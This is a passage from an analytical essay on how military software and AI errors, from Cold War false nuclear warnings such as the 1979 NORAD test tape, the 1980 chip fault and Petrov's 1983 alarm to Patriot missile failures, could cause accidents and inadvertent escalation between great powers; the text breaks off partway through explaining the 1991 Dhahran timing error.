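# Military accidents involving software and AI, and the risk of war between great powers

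## What a military software accident is and how one could lead to war

In November 1979, computers at the US missile-warning centre falsely reported a major Soviet nuclear attack. In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for a hostile aircraft. In August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten of its sailors died.

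Software contributed to all three in different ways, and nobody wanted any of them. Only two were accidents, in the sense of unintended events that cause death, damage or an unintended use of force. The 1979 warning was a near miss, an error that could have led to an accident or an attack but was caught or came to nothing. It was also a false alarm, a warning of an attack that is not happening. Not every false alarm is a near miss, since an operator may dismiss one within seconds, and some near misses involve no alarm. In spring 2026, for example, US forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's false statement about its cargo when officials checked the underlying information and called the operation off, according to a CNN investigation that NDTV recounted in *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026).

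An accident can be "unintended" even when the crew meant to fire. The Vincennes crew fired deliberately but did not mean to kill airline passengers. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs autonomous weapons in the US forces, calls this an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, also involves deliberate fire at an unintended target.

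An unauthorised act is different, because the person who commits it knows what they are doing and lacks permission. They may also understand the situation accurately. Some cases fall in between, when forces follow standing procedures that national leaders do not know about, as some American units did during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Those units had formal authority, but no national leader intended what they did.

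Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side's action provokes a response that it did not intend or foresee, and the conflict grows as a result. The action can be deliberate, as in autumn 1950, when US-led United Nations forces advanced into North Korea and brought China into the war. American officials had considered that possibility and dismissed it. An accident can also set off inadvertent escalation. Even if the other government retaliates deliberately, the escalation is still inadvertent for the side that made the mistake.

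### Three ways for software to fail

Engineers usually define a software failure as code not doing what its written specification requires. Among well-known military cases, the timing error that let an Iraqi missile past a Patriot air-defence battery in 1991 probably comes closest to fitting this definition. But the political scientist Jeffrey Ding points out in *Machine Failing* (2024) that part of the problem was an assumption about how long crews would leave the computer running.

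Code can also cause a disaster by doing exactly what its specification requires, if the specification is bad. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2019) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When the lander opened its legs on the way down, the movement produced spurious signals, as engineers had expected. But the programmers' colleagues had told them that such signals meant touchdown, so the software shut off the engines and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both worked, but the designers had not considered how they would interact.

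Her other example comes from the US Navy. Some aircraft were transporting missiles, and one pilot, following a planned test, aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody there knew that the software would substitute another missile whenever the chosen one was badly placed. Because an antenna stood between the dummy and the target, the software fired a live missile instead.

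Software that works but misleads its users can cause accidents. Designers of some drone controls gave the buttons for different settings so little visual contrast that operators crashed the aircraft. Software like this can pass every technical test in its contract. In a magazine column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, Leveson blames unsafe requirements for virtually all accidents involving software, but that is plausible only if a confusing screen counts as a bad requirement. It seems better to treat misleading software as a separate kind of failure.

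Who gets the blame also depends on the definition. Ding notes that the Navy's report on the McCain blamed the crew on the ground that the software had performed flawlessly, which follows only if failure means broken code. For weapons with autonomous functions, the Department of Defense now uses a much wider definition that includes human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, coding errors, enemy jamming and unforeseen battlefield situations. By that standard the McCain's controls would count as a failure, although the department's directive covers weapons, not steering.

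Broken code, bad specifications and misleading displays also call for different remedies. Testers can find broken code by comparing a program with its specification, but that comparison cannot reveal errors in the specification itself. Engineers may discover that a display is misleading only when they watch tired sailors or soldiers use it in a hurry.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even if engineers removed every fault of these three kinds, most alarms could still be false where attacks are rare. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The base rate is the share of real attackers among all the objects a detector examines.

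Take some invented numbers. A detector catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless objects. It examines 10,000 objects, of which one is an attacker. On average it will flag 0.99 attackers and about 10 harmless objects (0.001 × 9,999), so there are about ten false alarms for each true one. The probability that any given alarm is real is

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 9.999) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9%. An operator who hears that the machine is "99% accurate" may easily suppose that the figure is 99%.

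A detector that never missed an attacker would raise the probability that an alarm is real only from 9.0% to 9.1%. The rate at which the detector wrongly flags harmless objects matters far more, but for nine in ten alarms to be genuine, that rate would have to fall to about 1 in 90,000. Adding a second detector of the same quality and acting only when both agree would raise the probability that an alarm is real to about 99%, but it would also raise the miss rate from 1% to 2%. This calculation holds only if the two detectors make their mistakes independently, which they do not if the same flock of birds or the same corrupted data can fool both.

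The share of alarms that are real also depends on how many attackers are present. If 100 of the 10,000 objects are attackers, about 91% of alarms are real, but if none are, every alarm is false, however good the equipment. If a crew learned to trust its screen in exercises full of enemy aircraft, that trust may be misplaced on a quiet day, or in a war in which the enemy rarely flies.

In the 2003 Iraq war, friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The US-led coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days of major combat while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles, according to a Defense Science Board review reported by SpaceNews. That is more than 4,500 sorties per missile. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of all Patriot engagements in that campaign. This figure is based on a handful of cases and counts engagements rather than alarms, so it can't be used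 as a false-alarm rate. But it is consistent with what one would expect when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber targets.

### Automation, machine learning and autonomy

Automation is a machine doing a set task by fixed rules, such as an autopilot that holds a ship on course. In machine learning, engineers fit the software's behaviour to data instead of writing out each rule. When a rule-based program gives a wrong answer, an investigator can in principle trace it to a line of code or a requirement, but with machine learning there may be no such line. Chatbots run on language models, which are a type of machine learning. As NDTV explains, these models generate answers from patterns in their training data, and the answers can be fluent but wrong. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact.

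Autonomy is about who picks the target. There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the American definitions depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. The Department of Defense directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised" if a human can step in and stop it before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, though software may find and rank the targets and time the shot.

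A weapon can therefore be autonomous without machine learning, such as an air-defence battery that fires by itself according to rules from the 1980s. A chatbot that helps an analyst write an intelligence report uses machine learning but is not a weapon. The directive applies only to weapons, so its safeguards would not have covered the error about the Chinese ship.

The boundary may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy* (July 2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the new version should treat software that selects targets and directs weapons as an autonomous weapon in its own right, because the lethal decision will increasingly lie in that software. The argument seems sound, but the proposed definition would apparently still exclude a program that only supplies a false fact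 to a human planner.

### From a flaw to a war

A flaw in military software could lead to war by causing an accident. The flaw produces a false picture of the situation, and a person or machine acts on that picture and causes the accident. A rival government then forms a view of what happened and why, and either escalates or holds back.

Leveson criticizes models of this kind. Engineers have traditionally explained accidents as chains of failure events, and she argues that such chains leave out both accidents in which no part failed and the ways later events feed back into earlier ones. Both points are fair, so "flaw" has to include bad specifications and misleading displays, and the chain can contain loops. For example, if a rival puts its forces on alert after an accident, the first side's sensors will detect new and alarming activity.

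Analysts who examined the US missile-defence system shortly before its deployment found flaws of the kind Leveson has in mind. She illustrates them with a fictional version of the system. Its fire-control computer sends a "fire enable" command to the launcher once an operator has given permission to shoot and the computer has at least one active track, meaning a tracked object that it still treats as live. Operators can set a track to become inactive after a period without radar contact, after the predicted impact time, or after a confirmed interception. If an operator switched off all three options, old tracks would stay active indefinitely. A mistaken permission to shoot would then enable the launcher immediately, even with no threat in the sky. A launch would require further errors, but every component would be working as its designers intended.

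Careful analysis and testing can stop the chain at the flaw. The Department of Defense requires testing under realistic conditions and against opponents who adapt. Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 also treat AI-generated code as unverified and require a human to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This kind of code review should catch coding errors more reliably than it catches bad specifications. Leveson doubts that anyone can foresee everything a complex system will do, and would simplify critical systems.

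If the flaw survives, somebody may still notice that the picture is false. In Leveson's account of this link, the person or machine controlling a process works from a model of it, and accidents often follow when the model doesn't match the real situation. For example, a pilot believes that a friendly aircraft is hostile and shoots. A second, independent sensor can expose the mismatch. So can identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that sends a coded signal to an aircraft and uses the reply to tell whether it is friendly. Sometimes an officer only needs to ask where a claim came from, which is roughly how the boarding of the Chinese ship was called off.

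The next barrier is a person with the authority and time to refuse, or a machine that breaks off the engagement. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask an operator. Two things weaken this barrier. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, especially when it has usually been right. The other is tight coupling, a design in which one step triggers the next so fast that a person may have only seconds to step in.

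Design can limit the harm even after a wrong action. American engineers kept software out of the mechanisms that prevent a nuclear bomb from detonating by accident. They relied on simple mechanical devices that isolate the weapon or make it inoperable. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and at Thule in Greenland in 1968, and neither crash caused a nuclear explosion.

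If a software accident kills people, whether it leads to war depends on how the rival government interprets it. That government cannot inspect the code to confirm that it was an accident, and a country that had attacked on purpose would also blame a software error. The rival is more likely to believe the explanation if the other side admits the error quickly, offers evidence that can be checked and can be reached by phone, and less likely to believe it if the two countries are already in a crisis.

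Leaders then decide how to respond. Provocative incidents can escalate a crisis, but wars have rarely broken out without policymakers' authorisation, according to CNAS (2024), another Washington research institute. A shootdown or a collision usually leaves a government hours or days to think. A false warning of nuclear attack may leave only minutes, and it can skip most of the chain, because leaders who believe that missiles are already in flight may retaliate before any accident has happened.

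## False warnings of nuclear attack in the Cold War

During the Cold War, a missile from a Soviet silo took about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine off the American coast took far less. In that time, sensors had to detect the launch, computers had to work out the number of missiles, officers had to judge whether the attack was real, and the president had to decide whether to retaliate before the missiles landed. The Union of Concerned Scientists says in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the president had perhaps 10 of the 30 minutes to decide. Robert Gates, who worked in the Carter White House and later became defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that the president had three to seven minutes.

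### From the sensor to the president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated a run of false alarms, gives a detailed public description of the American system. Satellites looked first for the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. The two kinds of sensor relied on different physics, so whatever caused a false detection in one was unlikely to cause one in the other. Satellites would detect a launch almost at once, coastal radars would pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and radars in the far north would pick up land-based missiles several minutes after that.

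Before the satellites came into service, the northern radars gave about 15 minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. The satellites raised that to 25 to 30 minutes. An older radar network gave three to seven minutes' warning of missiles from nearby submarines.

The sensors sent data to computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, its backup in Maryland, and the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the newest coastal radars also sent their data directly to all four posts, so an officer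 at SAC could compare NORAD's results with the data from those sensors.

When the data looked odd or threatening, duty officers at the four posts held a Missile Display Conference by telephone. If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to help forces survive. A Missile Attack Conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had convened one by October 1980.

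SAC did not wait for these conferences. Its duty officer had orders to send bomber crews to their aircraft at any sign of missiles, because a missile could destroy any aircraft still on the ground. An attack on the Soviet Union would have needed orders from much higher up, but a false alarm could send bomber crews on their way to their aircraft in under two minutes.

A false alarm on 3 October 1979 shows how little time officials would have had to respond to a missile launched from a submarine. At four in the morning the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. One of three radars on the West Coast indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Strictly, the duty officer should then have called Brzezinski and the defence secretary, but held off because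 no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was already passing. In a memorandum written that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". He could have put the president on the line instantly, but the data were too uncertain for a confident decision.

Investigators were slow to find a cause. Two days later, in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979), Odom reported that a falling Soviet space object was a possible cause but looked less and less likely, partly because the radar's software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. Hart and Goldwater still blamed a falling rocket body. If they were right, the software failed to make a distinction it was specifically designed to make.

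### How many false alarms there were

Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 "routine" Missile Display Conferences between January 1979 and June 1980. Officers held these conferences about events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, sometimes only because somebody had moved or adjusted a sensor, so the total is not a count of false alarms. In the same 18 months, they held another 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America, 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. None of the 147 turned out to be an attack, as we would expect from the base-rate problem.

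Only four alarms led to a Threat Assessment Conference. The first was the Oregon alarm. The second, in November 1979, and the fourth, on 3 June 1980, came from faults in NORAD's own computer system. The third came in March 1980, after Soviet submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise. The possible impact area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, 1980). Officers ended the conference after five minutes, once they knew the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), lists a fifth conference, on 6 June 1980. This seems to be a mistake, since White House staff noted that day, in *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), that the alarm had not led to a Threat Assessment Conference.

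Other officials used a much narrower definition. *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (Brzezinski, 1978), written for President Carter, listed seven false alarms since 1960 and reported that NORAD's commander had given each a confidence rating of "no". Nobody knows how many false alarms came from computers. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that NORAD's computers and communications equipment sent out false data perhaps two or three times a year, but NORAD kept no records of this before June 1980.

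The earliest well-known case dates from October 1960, when a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon and the system reported a missile attack. The radar had correctly detected something large coming over the horizon where Soviet missiles would appear, but its designers had not allowed for the moon. Accounts of the reaction range from a calm check of the equipment to near panic.

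### The Cuban missile crisis, October 1962

Two years later the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and put its forces on alert. For a long time, the public knew almost nothing about the false alarms that followed. The political scientist Scott Sagan reconstructed them in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and later lists, such as one from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, follow his account where others differ.

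On the night of 25 October, according to Sagan, a guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm, which involved no computers, also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired it wrongly, so it sounded the klaxon that ordered nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots knew there would be no practice drills during the alert, so they believed war had begun. They were about to take off when an officer who had learned from Duluth that the alarm was a mistake drove towards them, flashing the car's lights.

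Software contributed to the false alarm at Moorestown, New Jersey. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force turned a radar there towards Cuba, where it had little warning coverage. Shortly before nine on the morning of 28 October, the operators told NORAD that a missile was heading for Florida and would hit the Tampa area at 9:02. They had been running a tape that simulated a launch from Cuba, and a satellite came over the horizon at the same time, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa* also recounts. Sagan found that the usual checks were missing, because overlapping radars were not operating and the office that normally warned Moorestown of passing satellites had been given other work. NORAD became sure that the alarm was false only when 9:02 passed without an explosion.

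That day the operators of a brand-new radar at Laredo, Texas, mistook another satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD staff thought the report came from the Moorestown radar, which they considered more reliable, and Moorestown's crew did not correct them.

Missile tests added to the confusion. On 26 October the Moorestown crew nearly mistook an American test launch from Florida for an attack, because nobody had told them about it. Commanders then postponed similar launches until the crisis ended. On the same day the Air Force fired an Atlas missile from California across the Pacific, in a test scheduled before the crisis. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy, notes that the Soviet Union fortunately had no early-warning satellite to detect it.

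The most dangerous of the incidents may have involved no false alarm. On 27 October an American U-2 spy plane strayed over the Chukotka Peninsula in the Soviet far east, and Soviet fighters took off to chase it. Two American fighters went up to escort it home. According to *Too Close for Comfort*, a Chatham House report on near nuclear use (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), ground crews had replaced the American fighters' ordinary air-to-air missiles with nuclear ones. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote to President Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

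Computers played little part in most of these incidents. Many of the hazards came from the alert itself, such as hastily redirected radars, new stations with inexperienced crews, and fighters carrying nuclear weapons on missions that did not require them. By 1979 NORAD depended far more on computers.

### Test data in the live system, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, data simulating a Soviet attack entered the computers NORAD was using to watch for a real one. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching. The total reached 1,400 missiles of all kinds, according to the National Security Archive. The system passed such warnings on automatically, so the same picture appeared at SAC and the Pentagon. It also went to command centres in Canada and Britain.

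Engineers were testing NORAD's new computer system, known as 427M, with attack-simulation software when the software's output crossed into the live display. Nobody could reproduce the fault. According to a U.S. Space Force account, the test was meant to use an off-line backup. In March 1980 NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, still could not tell the Air Force whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. The more common account, which the Union of Concerned Scientists repeats, is that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive calls the press reports behind that account a distortion.

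Such a mistake was possible because NORAD was developing and testing software on its live warning system. Its officers had asked for a separate computer to do this safely, in 1974 according to slides by the engineer Travaglini, but were refused the money. GAO also found that the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use standard command computers that were too small for its work and poorly suited to responding in real time. The new system was five years late.

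Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists also says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. But Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in a memorandum, which Odom (1979) forwarded under the title *NORAD False Alarm*, that no nuclear-armed aircraft was activated and no American nuclear force went to a higher alert. Brown's memorandum seems the better evidence, despite his obvious interest in reassuring the president, because it was a top-secret account written within two weeks of the event, on a point that Carter's staff could easily check.

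Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing, which exposed the error. According to Brown, the Threat Assessment Conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the false data lasted three minutes and that NORAD assessed after eight minutes that no attack was under way. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way, but Brown's account makes that hard to believe.

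Brown assured Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without advance coordination had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence. Four months later, despite the ban, test data went out as real twice in two days. On 5 March 1980 a computer at a West Coast radar that was not yet in service matched a simulated target to a real one. On 6 March an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, after either receiving a mistaken instruction or mishearing a correct one. No forces reacted to either error. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) shows that precautions kept the errors from going further. A general was monitoring each test, and for the second the other command posts had 72 hours' notice and an open telephone line.

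The lasting remedy was the separate computer centre that NORAD had originally wanted. It cost $16 million and began operating outside the mountain in September 1980.

Five days after the false alarm, Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that American leaders had not been told about it. It is not clear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the alert before the newspapers reported it. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign, and the United States replied that it was "inaccurate and unacceptable". But Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Soviets had a point. He wrote that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that officials had grown complacent about them.

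### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD continuously sent a filler message to the other command posts to check that its lines were open. The message had the same format as a warning of a real attack, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a chip in the device that assembled these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

On 28 May, screens at SAC and the standby command post showed thousands of missiles for about six seconds. Officers recognised the fault and took no action. The alarm on 3 June lasted much longer. At 2:26 a.m. in Washington, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the number soon rose to 200. SAC staff called NORAD, whose officers had no sign of any launch. SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft anyway and had them start their engines.

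The screen then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Six minutes after the first warning, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. At twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards it showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already. By then, every command post was convinced that the data were false. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a Threat Assessment Conference, mainly to make sure everybody knew this, but convening one automatically triggered further precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after officers had established that there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first warning, and SAC stood down a minute later.

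According to Hart and Goldwater, the error was recognizable because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts had different numbers. NORAD's staff were best placed to find the source, but they could not see the false data. Their own screens received data by another route, and they had no display of what NORAD was sending to everybody else.

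NORAD then installed a program to catch the fault and ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce it. On the afternoon of 6 June the fault reappeared, the program did not stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. That alert lasted 17 minutes. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the three incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and called the situation "very serious". He remained confident that people would catch such errors before anyone did something irreversible.

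Newspapers blamed a 46-cent chip. The contractor's engineers also traced the fault to the chip, after laboratories had ruled out tarnish on its pins, but NORAD could not make it fail again in later tests. The chip's failure caused alarms because somebody had chosen a test message that a single wrong digit could turn into a report of a nuclear attack, and because no software checked outgoing messages against the input data.

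In response, NORAD adopted a plain communications message for testing its lines, added checks on outgoing data and installed a screen that showed its staff what the other posts were receiving. Its commander now had to release every warning message. SAC's duty officer had previously alerted the crews at any indication of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's figures with the sensors' before doing so. These changes fixed this fault, but in 1985 GAO reported that false events were still occurring.

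A famous story about Brzezinski probably belongs to this alarm. According to Gates, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep, thinking that everyone would be dead in half an hour, and was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other systems had detected nothing. Gates blames an exercise tape, and the National Security Archive's 2012 account accordingly dates the calls to November 1979. Lewis and colleagues date them to 3 June 1980 and give the first number as 220. The hour fits June, and so do the figures 220 and 2,200, which contain only 2s and 0s. Odom did follow the conference that night, and called it "eerie". But the story reached the public sixteen years later, in a memoir, and according to the official chronologies of the June alarm, every command post doubted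 the data within minutes. If Brzezinski did come within a minute of calling Carter, the duty officers' doubts were reaching the White House very slowly.

### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

The Soviet Union had only recently put its early-warning satellites, known as Oko, into service. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* notes that, unlike the American satellites, they watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that the flame of a rising rocket would stand out against the blackness of space. This avoided most reflections from the ground, but around the autumn equinox the sun, the satellite and the missile fields could line up so that sunlight reflected off high clouds looked like a rocket flame.

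Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded at Serpukhov-15, the satellite control centre south of Moscow. The computers showed one launch from the United States and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Relations with Washington were very poor because a Soviet pilot had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard three weeks earlier. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was covering someone else's shift.

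Petrov doubted the warning because he had been taught that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The system also could not detect the missiles' exhaust trails. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, but he could not be sure until 15 to 20 minutes later, when no missiles had arrived. There is no public evidence that Soviet forces moved. Soviet engineers reportedly corrected the fault afterwards by comparing the satellites' data with data from a satellite in a different orbit.

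Petrov had no missiles to launch. His job was to assess the satellite data and report, and he reported the alarm as false. Lewis and colleagues write that protocol required him to relay the warning of an attack at once to the General Staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, so he may have broken the rules by calling it false. Popular accounts often say wrongly that he refused to launch missiles, or that he saved the world by keeping the alarm to himself.

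It is much harder to establish whether Petrov prevented a war. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that if he had passed the warning on as genuine, somebody above him might have doubted it for the same reasons. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that the Soviet Union would never have decided to use nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system, and that ground radars and other sources would have had to confirm an attack. Russia had an interest in saying this, but requiring confirmation was also sensible practice. However, Lewis and colleagues give Soviet leaders only eight to ten minutes to retaliate, and Petrov needed 15 to 20 to be certain. Leaders who insisted on confirmation would have risked being hit first, and nobody knows whether Andropov would have accepted that risk.

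The evidence is also much thinner than for the American alarms. Most of the details come from interviews that Petrov gave years later, and historians have nothing from Moscow like Brown's minute-by-minute memoranda to Carter. Valery Yarynich, a former senior officer in Soviet nuclear command, said that such alarms were frequent, which suggests that Petrov's colleagues had some experience in dismissing them.

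### How close to war?

Even at the time, American officials disagreed about how close the false alarms had come to causing a war. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June 1980 alarms had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war, because people had correctly recognized the machines' errors. GAO wrote a few months later that NORAD's false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis".

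Scholars have divided along similar lines. Sagan thinks officials drew too much comfort from these episodes. A false alarm that coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis might have led nervous commanders to launch their bombers or worse. He also thinks that by blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape, officials avoided asking how they had designed the system. Lewis and colleagues examined thirteen cases of near nuclear use from 1962 to 2002 and concluded that the world had been lucky and that individuals had often averted disaster by disobeying protocol. One of those colleagues, Benoît Pelopidas, later proposed a definition of luck in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), which counts an outcome as lucky if controls failed or if something other than the controls prevented disaster.

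The French strategist Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, rejects the argument that luck prevented nuclear war. He reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and concluded that the people in charge had been careful and responsible, with rare exceptions, and that none of the incidents came very close to nuclear war. The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is also sceptical of nuclear alarmism, and suggests that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably in 1962.

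Tertrais has the stronger argument about the American alarms of 1979 and 1980. Engineers had deliberately given the command posts an independent line to the sensors, and officers used it to establish within minutes that the alarms were false. Nobody had to disobey anything, so the description of lone individuals breaking protocol does not fit. By Pelopidas's definition, these outcomes were not lucky, because the intended control worked.

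*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, attributes some of the scepticism about the November 1979 warning to low tension between the superpowers. Low tension may have contributed, but officers dismissed the June 1980 warning just as firmly, after the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and relations had become much worse.

The Senate's figures allow a rough check of Sagan's worry about coincidence. The 147 conferences about possible threats took place over 547 days, or 26,256 half-hours. If such events occurred at random, the chance of one beginning during any particular half-hour false alarm was about 1 in 180. In peacetime, then, a real Soviet launch would rarely have coincided with a false alarm and made it look true. In a crisis, the events are not random, because both sides move forces, switch on new equipment and watch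 more closely. The coincidence at Moorestown, which was of the kind Sagan describes, happened during the Cuban missile crisis.

The incidents of 1962 are therefore much better evidence that luck mattered. At Moorestown the checks were missing and the alarm lasted until the predicted moment of impact. At Volk Field only an officer in a car stopped the interceptors from taking off. Neither incident came close to causing a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, because a single reported missile would probably not have persuaded Kennedy to order one and the interceptors were there to shoot down bombers. But there could still have been a serious accident, such as an interceptor crashing with its nuclear weapon or attacking an American bomber by mistake.

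In Petrov's case, a safeguard worked, but partly by luck. His job was to assess the data, and his reasoning depended on the false alarm showing only five missiles. Nothing in the system's design kept the number that low. If the reflected sunlight had registered as 200 missiles, the warning would have looked much more like the attack he had been trained to expect.

The safeguards also depended on having time to use them. In November 1979 the officers needed just under six minutes to reject a warning, although their own satellites contradicted it within one minute. Odom, a month earlier, had four or five minutes left and data from only one radar. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, argued that the United States made false warnings more dangerous in the late 1970s, when it added to its war plans the option of launching missiles before an incoming attack landed.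 A president who wanted to keep that option could not check a warning by waiting to see whether a bomb exploded, as NORAD had done at Moorestown.

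## Patriot missile batteries: the missed Scud of 1991 and the friendly fire of 2003

Officers at the American command posts could reject false warnings because they had several minutes and a separate line to the sensors. Crews of the Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, have sometimes had only one minute and little information except from their own radar. In February 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud, and the short-range ballistic missile killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

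### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has one radar, a control station and eight launchers. Six batteries usually form a battalion, whose coordination centre directs them and links them to higher command.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains how a battery tracks a Scud. The radar sweeps the sky until it detects a possible Scud. The computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where the object will be next. It then processes echoes only from a small region around that point, called the range gate, and discards the rest. If an object appears inside the gate, the computer treats it as a Scud, and the battery can fire. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer discards the real missile's echo.

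The computer also sorts objects into types, such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It classifies them based partly on how they fly and partly on whether they reply to IFF.

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only after an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the Army engineering psychologist John Hawley writes that automatic mode gives the crew few points at which to influence an engagement, although they can still abort a missile in flight.

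An engineer at the main contractor once told Hawley, who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, that the logic for automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles. Safeguard was designed to intercept warheads at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when letting one through could have been far worse than hitting the wrong object. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there may be many friendly aircraft.

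When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But engagements with ballistic missiles are too fast and complicated for a person to control each step, so in 1991 crews switched to automatic mode to fight the Scuds. Under the Department of Defense's current definitions, a Patriot in this mode would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

### A third of a second at Dhahran

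The failure in Saudi Arabia came from how the computer handled time. Its clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer had to convert that count into seconds to predict a missile's position. In binary, one tenth is an endless fraction, 0.000110011001100..., just as one third is in decimals. The computer cut the fraction off because its registers held only 24 bits.

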